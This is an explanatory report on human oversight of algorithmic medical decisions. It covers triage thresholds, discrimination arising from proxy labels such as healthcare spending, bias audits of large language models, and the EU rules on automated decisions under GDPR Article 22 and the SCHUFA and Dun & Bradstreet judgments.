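# Human oversight of algorithmic medical decisions and the proposal for a human guarantor

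## How algorithms enter medical decisions and what human oversight means

An algorithmic medical decision is a decision about a patient's care based wholly or partly on a score, label or recommendation computed by software. The software may use a simple points table or a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past patients' records and applies them to new patients. Hospitals use such programs to estimate, for example, which inpatients will deteriorate or be readmitted soon after discharge. Much of this work is risk stratification, sorting patients into groups by predicted risk or need, usually to decide who gets which care.

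Human oversight is supervision by people who can understand, disregard or correct a system's output, or stop the system. Laws and ethical codes increasingly require it for medical algorithms, but they leave largely open who should supervise, when, and whether that person must review every case.

Algorithmic decisions are already routine in many hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Their definition includes traditional statistical scores and administrative uses such as forecasting missed appointments. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, about nine in ten used it to predict inpatients' risks or the likely course of their illness, and about 45% used it to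 recommend treatments. Hospitals belonging to a larger system were more likely to use predictive AI (86%) than independent ones (37%).

The best-known figure for France comes from a July 2025 survey by the Fédération hospitalière de France, the federation of public hospitals. It found AI in working use at 65% of the 110 public establishments that took part, according to *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a working document from the national health authority on the good use of AI in care. This percentage is not directly comparable with the American one, because the French survey counted AI of any kind and hospitals that have AI may have been more likely to respond. Among doctors, more than 80% of respondents to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026),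 which covered 1,692 US physicians, use AI at work, but mostly to write notes and summarize documents.

### One patient in an emergency department

When a 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache, a nurse has to assign her an urgency level. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (immediate treatment) to 5 (can safely wait) and relies heavily on individual judgment. According to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a 2021 review of uses in healthcare epidemiology, the assigned levels vary widely between clinicians, and more than half of US patients are placed in level 3, where waits are long. Developers of triage software hoped to make the assignments more consistent and distribute patients better across the levels.

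*AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 economic evaluation of one such system at several US sites, describes how it works. The model uses information that the nurse already collects: age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. From these it estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in the hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will have emergency surgery within 12 hours of the department's decision on where to send them next, and that the hospital will admit them.

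A rule then converts these numbers into an urgency level. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the system recommends level 1 or 2; otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation in ordinary language, and the nurse can assign a different level.

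The threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose the model estimates the woman's risk of needing critical care at 12% (the figures here are invented). If the threshold is 10%, the system recommends level 2 and she goes near the front of the queue, but if it is 15%, the system recommends level 3 and she waits, although her headache, blood pressure and estimated risk are the same.

Under-triage may delay the recognition of patients who need closer watching, while over-triage can add to crowding and use up scarce resources (*Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, 2026). The choice of threshold implies a judgement about how these harms compare. If failing to flag a patient who becomes critically ill is *k* times as bad as flagging one who does not, then flagging a patient with risk *p* is the better choice when *p* × *k*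 > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *k*). A threshold of 10% fits a *k* of 9, and a threshold of 15% fits a *k* of a little under 6. A team that picks its threshold for another reason, perhaps to keep the number of alerts manageable, has still accepted a value of *k* before the patient arrives.

Because of her urgency level, she sees a doctor and gets a CT scan of the head. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of scan as a worked example. A tool analyzes the images, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency physician then reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides what to do. If the hospital also uses the score to set the order in which radiologists read scans, another threshold takes effect before any doctor has looked at the images. A patient whose bleed the tool misses stays in the ordinary queue.

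Software may also suggest her treatment. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right…* (Van Kolfschooten, 2024), a study of patients' rights under EU data protection law, describes tools that use a patient's records to estimate how that patient would fare under particular treatments. The doctor can accept or reject the suggestion, but earlier outputs have already influenced how soon the doctor saw her and how soon anyone read her scan. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a similar build-up within a single tool. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that a recommendation often rests on intermediate steps, including selecting which data are relevant, that the system has completed before a person sees anything.

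### Assisting, partly automated and fully automated systems

Van Kolfschooten sorts medical systems into three levels by how much they do without a person. An assisting system offers a suggestion. For instance, a skin cancer tool labels a photographed lesion benign or malignant, and the doctor looks at both the photograph and the label before making a diagnosis.

A partly automated system makes the decision itself but requires human input in certain cases. For example, a diagnostic program might sort images into positive and negative and show a clinician the original image only when the result is borderline.

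A fully automated system makes decisions, in principle, without any human involvement. Van Kolfschooten's example is an insulin pump that combines sensor readings with data on the wearer's activity, location and hand gestures, learns the wearer's habits, and delivers insulin accordingly. Existing automated pumps still needed wearers to enter their meals and exercise, and in 2024 van Kolfschooten thought developers had not entirely achieved full automation.

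The middle level is a somewhat suspect category because it describes the product rather than what happens to each patient. A clinician diagnoses patients with borderline images, but those with a clear negative get the program's diagnosis without any human review. The limits of the borderline band are thresholds too, so whoever sets them also determines how many patients a doctor will see. Renner and colleagues discuss this arrangement for screening, where no professional reviews the cases that the software marks as free of disease. They think it could make large-scale screening possible, but they consider it contrary to current law.

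### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Another set of terms describes the person's role. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines these terms. People in the loop take an active part in the system's operating cycle. People on the loop mainly supervise and intervene only when necessary. People in command determine how the system functions at a high level, which in a hospital would include deciding whether to use it and for which patients. When a system runs with no human input or intervention, the human is out of the loop.

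In the emergency department, the nurse who must enter the woman's urgency level is in the loop. A radiologist who may reorder a reading queue that the software has already sorted is on the loop. The managers who bought the scan-reading tool and restricted it to adults are in command.

These labels are useful but imprecise. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) object that people apply "in the loop" both to someone who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead, based on what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could take effect without the person's contribution, the role is constitutive, and Baum and Laux call the person "in the loop". If the decision would take effect anyway, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden it, the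 role is corrective, and the person is "on the loop".

Two hypothetical insulin pumps illustrate how human oversight can differ. One proposes a dose and waits for the wearer to confirm it. The other announces a dose and delivers it after thirty seconds unless the wearer cancels. Baum and Laux argue that the human role differs in kind between these designs, although an established engineering scale of automation places them at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, as if the second pump had only slightly more authority. The practical consequences support their argument. If the wearer falls asleep, the first pump delivers no insulin, while the second delivers the dose whether or not it is right.

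A harder case is the doctor who must sign every report but hardly reads them. On this account the doctor is in the loop, however routine signing has become, because the report has no effect without the signature. That seems correct as a description of the causal structure, but a doctor can sign two hundred reports an hour without checking any of them. Baum and Laux accept that being in the loop guarantees little, and say that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use that position effectively.

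Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of corrective supervision by when it happens. In synchronous supervision, someone watches the system as it runs and can step in before an output takes effect. In asynchronous supervision, someone reviews its results periodically, perhaps every week or month, which is too late for the patients in the sample but can change how the system handles later cases. In anticipatory supervision, people set limits in advance, such as the triage threshold, and may revise them once they have seen how the system behaves. The human guarantee, a French proposal for supervision at chosen critical points before and during an algorithm's use, relies heavily on the last two modes.

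### What makes supervision work

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organization assigns and trains people to monitor a system and intervene when something goes wrong. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They divide oversight into layers. A radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's report carries out real-time oversight. A developer who notices that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrains it carries out systemic oversight. They treat enforcing rules and contracts as a separate layer, such as when a hospital compliance officer orders retraining after reports from patients.

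The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, reasoning that it can matter most because a person can still act before the output affects anyone. This is clearly true for the woman with the headache, since an audit next month would be too late to help her. But some faults are hard to see in single cases. If the scan-reading tool misses bleeds more often in one group of patients than in another, a radiologist reading one evening's scans would have trouble noticing, but someone comparing results across several thousand scans could notice it.

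One weakness of real-time review is that the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms a judgment alongside the system from one whose judgment depends on the system's representation of the case. A radiologist who reads a scan before opening the software's result is closer to an independent check than one who starts from the regions it highlights, even if both sign the same form.

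Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might overlook a visible bleed because the software marked the scan as normal.

According to the EDPS, when an operator accepts an advisory system's output mainly because a machine produced it, the process has in effect become automated, even though a person formally decides. Bias is one reason operators defer to a system, but they may also hesitate to overrule it because they fear it will later prove right or because they feel unqualified to challenge a calculation on specialized data. The EDPS advises organizations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own and to design their oversight accordingly. The level of automation a manufacturer declares may therefore differ from the level in practice in a busy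 department.

Renner and colleagues list practical questions that hospitals have not settled: whether the supervisor should be the professional treating the patient or someone outside the case, what qualifications that person needs, when the supervision should take place, and what share of cases it should cover. No standard exists yet, and four groups disagree about what it should be. Supporters of the human guarantee want a designated person or panel to supervise an algorithm at the main steps of its development and use, and to answer for that supervision. Supporters of case-by-case review think a clinician must decide for every patient and the software should only advise. Advocates of autonomy would let some systems decide alone if good evidence has validated them for the task. Skeptics of required reviewers doubt that a human reviewer catches enough of the machine's errors to count as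 a safeguard, and they worry that the reviewer will be blamed for the errors that get through.

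## How sorting patients into groups can discriminate

A program that sorts patients can put one group at a disadvantage even when nobody intends it and the software never receives anyone's ethnicity. The cause may be the outcome that developers trained the model to predict, the patients whose records they used, the input variables or the threshold. A hospital may also cause the disadvantage by using the model on patients unlike those in the training data. The best-documented case concerns the predicted outcome.

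### Spending as a proxy for illness

Many US health systems run care programs that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to select the patients likely to benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used commercial product of this kind. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. Their sample included 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

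Each year the algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

The researchers compared Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

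The disparity came from the label, the outcome that a model is trained to predict. The manufacturer had chosen total medical spending in the following year as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for the need for care. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to incur average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients incurred $1,801 less per year, so accurate predictions of their spending understated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for insured patients, through transport problems or the demands of work and childcare, and that discrimination and mistrust also reduce the care Black patients receive.

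To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample, and the simulation raised their share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This often-repeated result describes an ideal with no predictive gap between the groups, which no working model achieved. The researchers also trained three models, identical except for the label they were trained to predict, and examined the top 3% of scores in each.

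| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the model worse at finding high-cost patients, which matters to a health system that runs the program mainly to save money.

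*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, cautions that these findings concern one algorithm at one medical center. However, the manufacturer confirmed the bias when it repeated the analysis on its national data for about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

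Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give the example of a model that uses past diagnoses to target cancer screening. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent areas partly because they screen more there. The model would direct still more screening to those areas, which would produce more diagnoses and seem to confirm its prediction.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital serves two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 patients. Illness is identical in the two groups, but the hospital spends 1,000 euros a year per point of illness on patients in A and 700 euros on patients in B.

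| Illness score | Patients in each group | Yearly cost per patient in A | Yearly cost per patient in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | €10,000 | €7,000 |
| 8 | 200 | €8,000 | €5,600 |
| 3 | 700 | €3,000 | €2,100 |

The hospital offers extra care to everyone whose predicted cost exceeds 6,500 euros. This rule selects 300 patients from A and 100 from B. All 200 patients in A with an illness score of 8 get extra care, but none of the 200 equally ill patients in B do.

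Every cost prediction is correct, and the rule has worked as designed. A reviewer who opens the file of one of those 200 patients in B sees a predicted cost of 5,600 euros and bills for the same amount a year later. A doctor might still think that this patient is ill enough to need extra help, but nothing in the file shows that an equally ill patient in A would have received it. A reviewer who samples only the selected patients would not open this file.

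If the hospital selects on illness instead, taking everyone with a score of 8 or more, it enrolls 300 patients from each group. That requires 600 places, but the old rule filled only 400. With 400 places, the hospital could take all 200 patients with a score of 10 and draw lots among the 400 with a score of 8, which would give each group about 200 places. About 100 patients in A would then lose places they would have had under the cost rule. A better label makes the selection fairer, but it doesn't add places, and someone has to defend the change to the patients who lose theirs.

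The hospital could also keep the cost predictions and lower the threshold to 5,500 euros. In this example the disparity disappears, because the patients who cost 5,600 euros now qualify, and the hospital again needs 600 places. So a small change in the threshold can hide a faulty label. The disparity would return as soon as the hospital raised the threshold to save money.

### Data, inputs, thresholds and new settings

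The training data may contain too few people from some groups. The Framingham Heart Study, the source of an influential heart-risk score, drew its participants from a racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts. According to Paulus and Kent, the score can lead to both over- and undertreatment of some ethnic minorities. They report a similar problem with polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers derived most of these scores from European populations, and the scores generally perform very poorly in other populations. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, describe melanoma software that works badly on darker skin because the image collections contain few examples of it. Collecting more data from the missing groups can help with these problems. It would not have helped with the spending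 label, because the model would still have predicted the wrong quantity, only more precisely.

Input variables can be inaccurate for one group, and a model that uses them reproduces the error. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes how differences in skin have led to systematic racial bias in the readings of pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen.

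Inputs can also stand in for ethnicity or income. Previous diagnoses and hospital stays, for example, partly reflect who was able to see a doctor. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, cite research in which a previous visit to one of a hospital's outpatient cardiologists was one of the strongest predictors of admission to its cardiology service. The share of patients who had made such a visit differed by race and ethnicity. A model that used these visits to predict who needs a cardiology bed would treat access to care as a sign of need.

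Removing ethnicity from the inputs doesn't solve this, as the spending algorithm showed. Adding inputs can make the problem worse when the label is biased. For instance, distance from a clinic may improve a forecast of spending because people who live far away get less care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, published in 2024, revisits the care-program case to examine how the choice of inputs affects selection. Developers can also deliberately use a stand-in to correct a disadvantage. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart risk leave out race but include an index of social deprivation for the patient's zip code.

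Older equations for estimating kidney function explicitly included race. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute. This rate is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, together with factors such as age and sex. The older equations gave a Black patient a higher estimate than an otherwise identical White patient. Their developers added this adjustment to make the estimates match measured kidney function in both groups.

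Critics objected that the adjustment made Black patients look healthier than they were and could delay specialist care or a transplant. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a formula gives a value of 18 without the adjustment, the adjustment adds 16%, and patients may join a transplant list at 20 or below. A White patient with a value of 18 can join, but a Black patient with the same blood test result gets a value of about 21 and has to wait.

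Many hospitals responded by reporting the unadjusted value for everyone. Coots and colleagues argue that this also causes problems, because the unadjusted value typically underestimates kidney function in Black patients and may have caused inappropriate diagnoses. Researchers then revised one of the main equations, replacing race with cystatin C, another substance measured in the blood, and got approximately correct estimates for both groups. This history makes it hard to defend a simple rule about race in formulas. The same estimate can determine both a patient's place on a transplant list and the dose of a drug, so an error that moves a patient up the list may also lead a doctor to prescribe too little.

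A threshold can affect groups unequally even when it is the same for everyone. Coots and colleagues applied a lung cancer risk model to data from a large US screening trial, using the recommended cutoff of 2% risk. Among participants who had lung cancer, the cutoff would have missed 44% of Hispanic patients, 28% of Asian patients, 13% of White patients and 10% of Black patients. These rates differ because estimated risks are distributed differently in each group.

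A model may also fail when a hospital uses it on a new population. One American heart failure score estimates a patient's risk of dying in the hospital and helps decide who gets intensive care. In its training data, Black patients died less often than expected, possibly because those who reached the participating hospitals had better access to care than most. Coots and colleagues warn against using the score in safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, because it might underestimate how likely Black patients there are to die. Zhang and Zhang describe the same risk when community clinics use software trained on records from leading hospitals.

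### What audits from 2025 and 2026 found

Many recent audits examine large language models, which hospitals are starting to use for documentation, triage and decision support. Researchers usually use a counterfactual method, in which they present the same case several times, change only the patient's described identity, and compare the answers. In one of the largest audits, Omar and colleagues ran nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) summarizes the result as medically unsupported differences by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity.

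Other studies broadly agree. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, calls such biases pervasive, though it includes older models such as GPT-3.5. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models, one of which suggested less pain medication for women. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found biases in emergency triage that depended on combinations of sex and race.

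*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), the best-controlled recent test of pain care, presented pain cases to 17 models in 24 configurations. Each case appeared under eight patient identities, sometimes stated outright and sometimes suggested only by a name. In contrast to the findings above, none of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of its two studies showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. The evidence on opioids was weaker because the smaller study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Results varied widely between models, with the same White male patient receiving the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. In this task, a hospital's choice of software would probably affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's race would.

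In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) found large effects in a different task. In October 2025 they asked a GPT-5 model to choose which of two patients should receive a scarce service, and told it that both had identical need, prognosis and expected benefit. Across 30,618 choices, being Indigenous rather than White raised a patient's chance of selection from 50% to about 81%, and being Black rather than White raised it to about 66%. Having a high-status job rather than hourly service work lowered it to about 31%. The model also chose the patient listed first in the prompt 77% of the time, a preference that no theory of fairness could justify.

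These results are compatible because a slight preference can decide the outcome when a model has to choose between two patients with the same need, but may hardly change a pain rating. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which switching between rating and ranking changed results about as much as demographic differences did. They also note that models often change their answers when researchers repeat an identical question. In one study of six models, this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases. Auditors who count changed answers without measuring this instability may mistake it for bias. Hospitals therefore need to test the exact configuration they plan to use, on the task they plan to give it. The direction of an error matters too, so *Counterfactual Auditing* separates undertriage from overtriage.

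Checking for a faulty label may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tried a detection method called AEquity on the health-cost problem. With records from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method could compare candidate labels and identify the one that minimized bias.

### When different treatment is medically justified

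Unequal selection rates don't by themselves show that a rule is unfair. Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions by whether patients have a stake in getting a particular score. They call a decision non-polar when patients only want the score to be correct, as when someone uses an estimate of heart risk to decide whether to take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. They argue that if ethnicity adds information about risk that the other inputs don't provide, leaving it out makes the advice worse for every group, and often worst for minorities, because the model then mostly reflects the majority.

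A decision is polar when one end of the scale is plainly better for the patient. A high score may get a patient an organ or an intensive care bed, or it may lead to an involuntary admission. Patients' interests conflict in such decisions, and moving someone up or down the list because of ethnicity raises the same objection as it would in lending.

Lung cancer screening shows how equal rates can cause harm. With the 2% cutoff, the model recommends scans for 74% of Black participants, 62% of White participants, and about 35% of Asian and Hispanic participants. To bring every group to 62%, a clinic would have to scan Asian and Hispanic patients with risks as low as 1.2% and turn away Black patients with risks below about 2.6%. Coots and colleagues conclude that both changes would hurt the people they were meant to protect, since some would undergo scans and biopsies with little to gain while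 others would miss scans they needed. This argument is convincing if the risk estimates are right and the cutoff marks the point where benefits outweigh harms. It fails if the label is biased, as it was in the care programs.

The gain from using ethnicity can also be small. Coots and colleagues built two illustrative diabetes models, one with race and ethnicity and one without. The model that included them was much more accurate, but both models would have given 94% of people the same screening advice, and most of the others were close to the threshold. Including race and ethnicity raised the overall benefit by an estimated 0.2%. This gain may not outweigh the risk of stigma or of encouraging doctors to think of race as biology. The medical case for different treatment is strongest when the difference reflects a patient's risk or likely benefit, rather than past access to care, and when no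 more direct measurement, such as cystatin C, can replace the group label.

Even with an unbiased model, people must choose which kind of equality they want. Paulus and Kent imagine a test that correctly flags 80% of people who will have a bad outcome and correctly clears 80% of those who won't. In a group where 20% will have the outcome, half of the flags are right. In a group where 30% will have it, about 63% are right, so a flag indicates a higher risk in the second group. Making a flag indicate the same risk in both groups would raise the second group's false alarm rate from 20% to about 39%. When the underlying rates differ, no realistic test can have the same error rates in both groups and also have its results indicate the same risk.

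### How European law tests indirect discrimination

*Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* (Lebret, 2023) sets out the European rules on discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it. The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers health care, and a separate directive covers sex discrimination in access to services. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights.

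A court first asks whether the people concerned are in comparable situations and whether the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. It then asks whether the rule is justified, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law usually doesn't allow this justification for direct discrimination, while the European Court of Human Rights considers it for both direct and indirect discrimination.

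Suppose groups A and B in the worked example differ by ethnic origin. If the court compares patients with equal predicted costs, the hospital has treated them alike. If it compares equally ill patients, the hospital has selected every patient with an illness score of 8 in A and none in B. Lebret notes that judges have wide discretion in choosing the comparison, and that the choice is politically significant. The second comparison fits the program's purpose better, and under it the hospital would have to show that it needed to predict costs. Directing scarce care to the sickest patients is a legitimate aim, but the hospital would struggle to show that predicting costs was necessary when it could use an illness score. A separate, lower threshold for B would also remove the gap, but it would treat patients differently by ethnic origin and could therefore lead to a claim of direct discrimination.

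The law gives weaker protection to groups that only the software identifies. A model might give low priority to patients who live far from the hospital, have recently moved and often cancel appointments. These patients have no common name or identity, and probably don't know that the model treats them alike. The EU directives on race and sex protect specific characteristics, which these patients may not share. The Convention and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights have open-ended lists of protected grounds, and the Strasbourg court has extended the Convention's list to disability, medical conditions and genetic features. But the court examines some grounds less strictly than others, and the Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law. It is unclear whether having recently moved and often canceling appointments would count as a protected status.

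A model might also disadvantage people with a combination of protected characteristics, such as older migrant women, without disadvantaging older people, migrants or women as a whole. Neither European court has formally recognized this kind of intersectional discrimination, according to Lebret, although machine learning is well suited to finding such combinations. Homelessness may also fall outside the listed grounds. Young and Matthews cite a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to change priorities in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not.

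Data protection law offers only partial protection. In *Challenges and Legal Gaps of Genetic Profiling*, Sariyar and Schlünder (2019) observe that the law governs personal data, but developers can often build a group profile from anonymous records. A company could learn that people with a certain genetic pattern are more likely to develop diabetes without processing any identifiable person's data. Individuals may then face decisions based on the profile, and how the law defines that profile may determine some of their rights. They add that discrimination is hard to prove when the person affected can't see how the decision was made.

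### Looking at one patient and looking across groups

The case for human supervision of sorting is that someone has to decide whether to predict spending or illness, where to set the threshold, and which kind of equality to give up. Accuracy statistics can't settle these choices, and a hospital that disadvantages a protected group has to justify its rule. In *Implications juridiques et éthiques des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle*, Besse, Besse-Patin and Castets-Renard (2020) call for health authorities to check for bias before certifying a device, and for a responsible person to be identifiable at each stage, from data collection and training to validation, certification and use.

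This argument supports supervising both decisions about individual patients and results across groups, but it doesn't establish that a person should decide every case. Paulus and Kent point out that replacing an algorithm with a human decision-maker hides the problem of fairness without solving it, because a written formula is easier to inspect than a doctor's intuition.

A nurse can notice that a patient is struggling to breathe although the oximeter reading looks normal, or that a diagnosis is missing from the record because the patient has no regular doctor. Evidence from practice is needed to show whether reviewers do correct bias.

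Other faults, like those of the scan-reading tool that misses more bleeds in one group, show up only across many patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalizations, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The problem was overall accuracy rather than discrimination, but clinicians who saw one alert at a time were poorly placed to detect either.

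Auditors comparing groups have to measure the right outcome. If auditors in the worked example compared predicted with actual costs, they would find perfect accuracy in both groups and approve the rule. They would need an independent measure of illness, and records for the patients the rule rejected. They would also need to know each patient's group, and ethnicity is often missing or wrong in health records. If a group exists only in the model's calculations, the records have no category for it, so auditors would have to search for patients with unexpectedly poor results and work out what they have in common.

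## What European law requires

Two EU laws contain the main rules on human oversight of medical algorithms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people that software makes on its own, whether the software uses machine learning or a simple points table. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the suppliers and users of certain risky systems to arrange human supervision. Because the GDPR rule applies to decisions about individual patients and the AI Act's rules apply to systems, a hospital can comply with one law and break the other.

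### When the GDPR lets software decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted it for the first time in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. It lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

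- There must be a decision about the person.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as health or behavior.
- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU read it as a prohibition in principle, so a hospital can violate it even if the patient never objects. Software may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it and lays down safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization responsible for the data must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorizing automated decisions must guarantee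 the same rights.

This human intervention comes after the decision. Once an exception applies, Article 22 does not require anyone to approve the output before it takes effect.

Even when one of the three exceptions applies, the decision may not rest on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented to that use, or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. The same restriction covers genetic data and data revealing ethnic origin.

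Hospitals normally handle medical records on the legal ground that providing care requires it. That isn't one of the two grounds allowed under Article 22, and neither is protecting a patient's vital interests. A hospital may therefore record a patient's blood pressure and show it to a nurse without asking for consent under the GDPR, but it needs explicit consent or a special law to let software act on the reading without human involvement if the effect is significant.

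Consent is a poor basis for automation in an emergency department. It has to be freely given, and a woman with a sudden, severe headache can't properly consider how the hospital should sort its queue. Some patients will refuse or be unconscious, so the department would still need nurses who can do triage. A recital of the GDPR (an introductory passage that guides interpretation but isn't legally binding) also states that such automated decisions should not concern children.

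### The two credit-scoring judgments

In SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its business customers decided whether to sign a contract.

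The CJEU rejected that argument. It interpreted "decision" broadly, so that the term can include calculating a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it, and left the German court to determine whether German law authorized such a decision.

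One practical reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer would have no one to ask for an explanation of the score. The agency would have no duty to explain it, and the bank couldn't because it generally didn't have the information.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. This didn't explain the refusal, and the information the credit company supplied even suggested that her credit was good.

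The court held that the GDPR gives a person in this position a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and why it produced that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, a patient might learn that a slightly higher heart rate would have put her in a more urgent category.

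A company also can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing a trade secret. It has to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. The ruling is of limited help for medical software, because the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22.

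### Does a score that a doctor nearly always follows count?

The CJEU has ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision when banks draw strongly on it, but it has not ruled on clinical scores. If a doctor follows a risk score almost every time, a patient could argue that the doctor also draws strongly on it and that the score is therefore the decision. Hamburg's data protection authority moved towards this view on the day of the judgment. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, it compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for other people to make.

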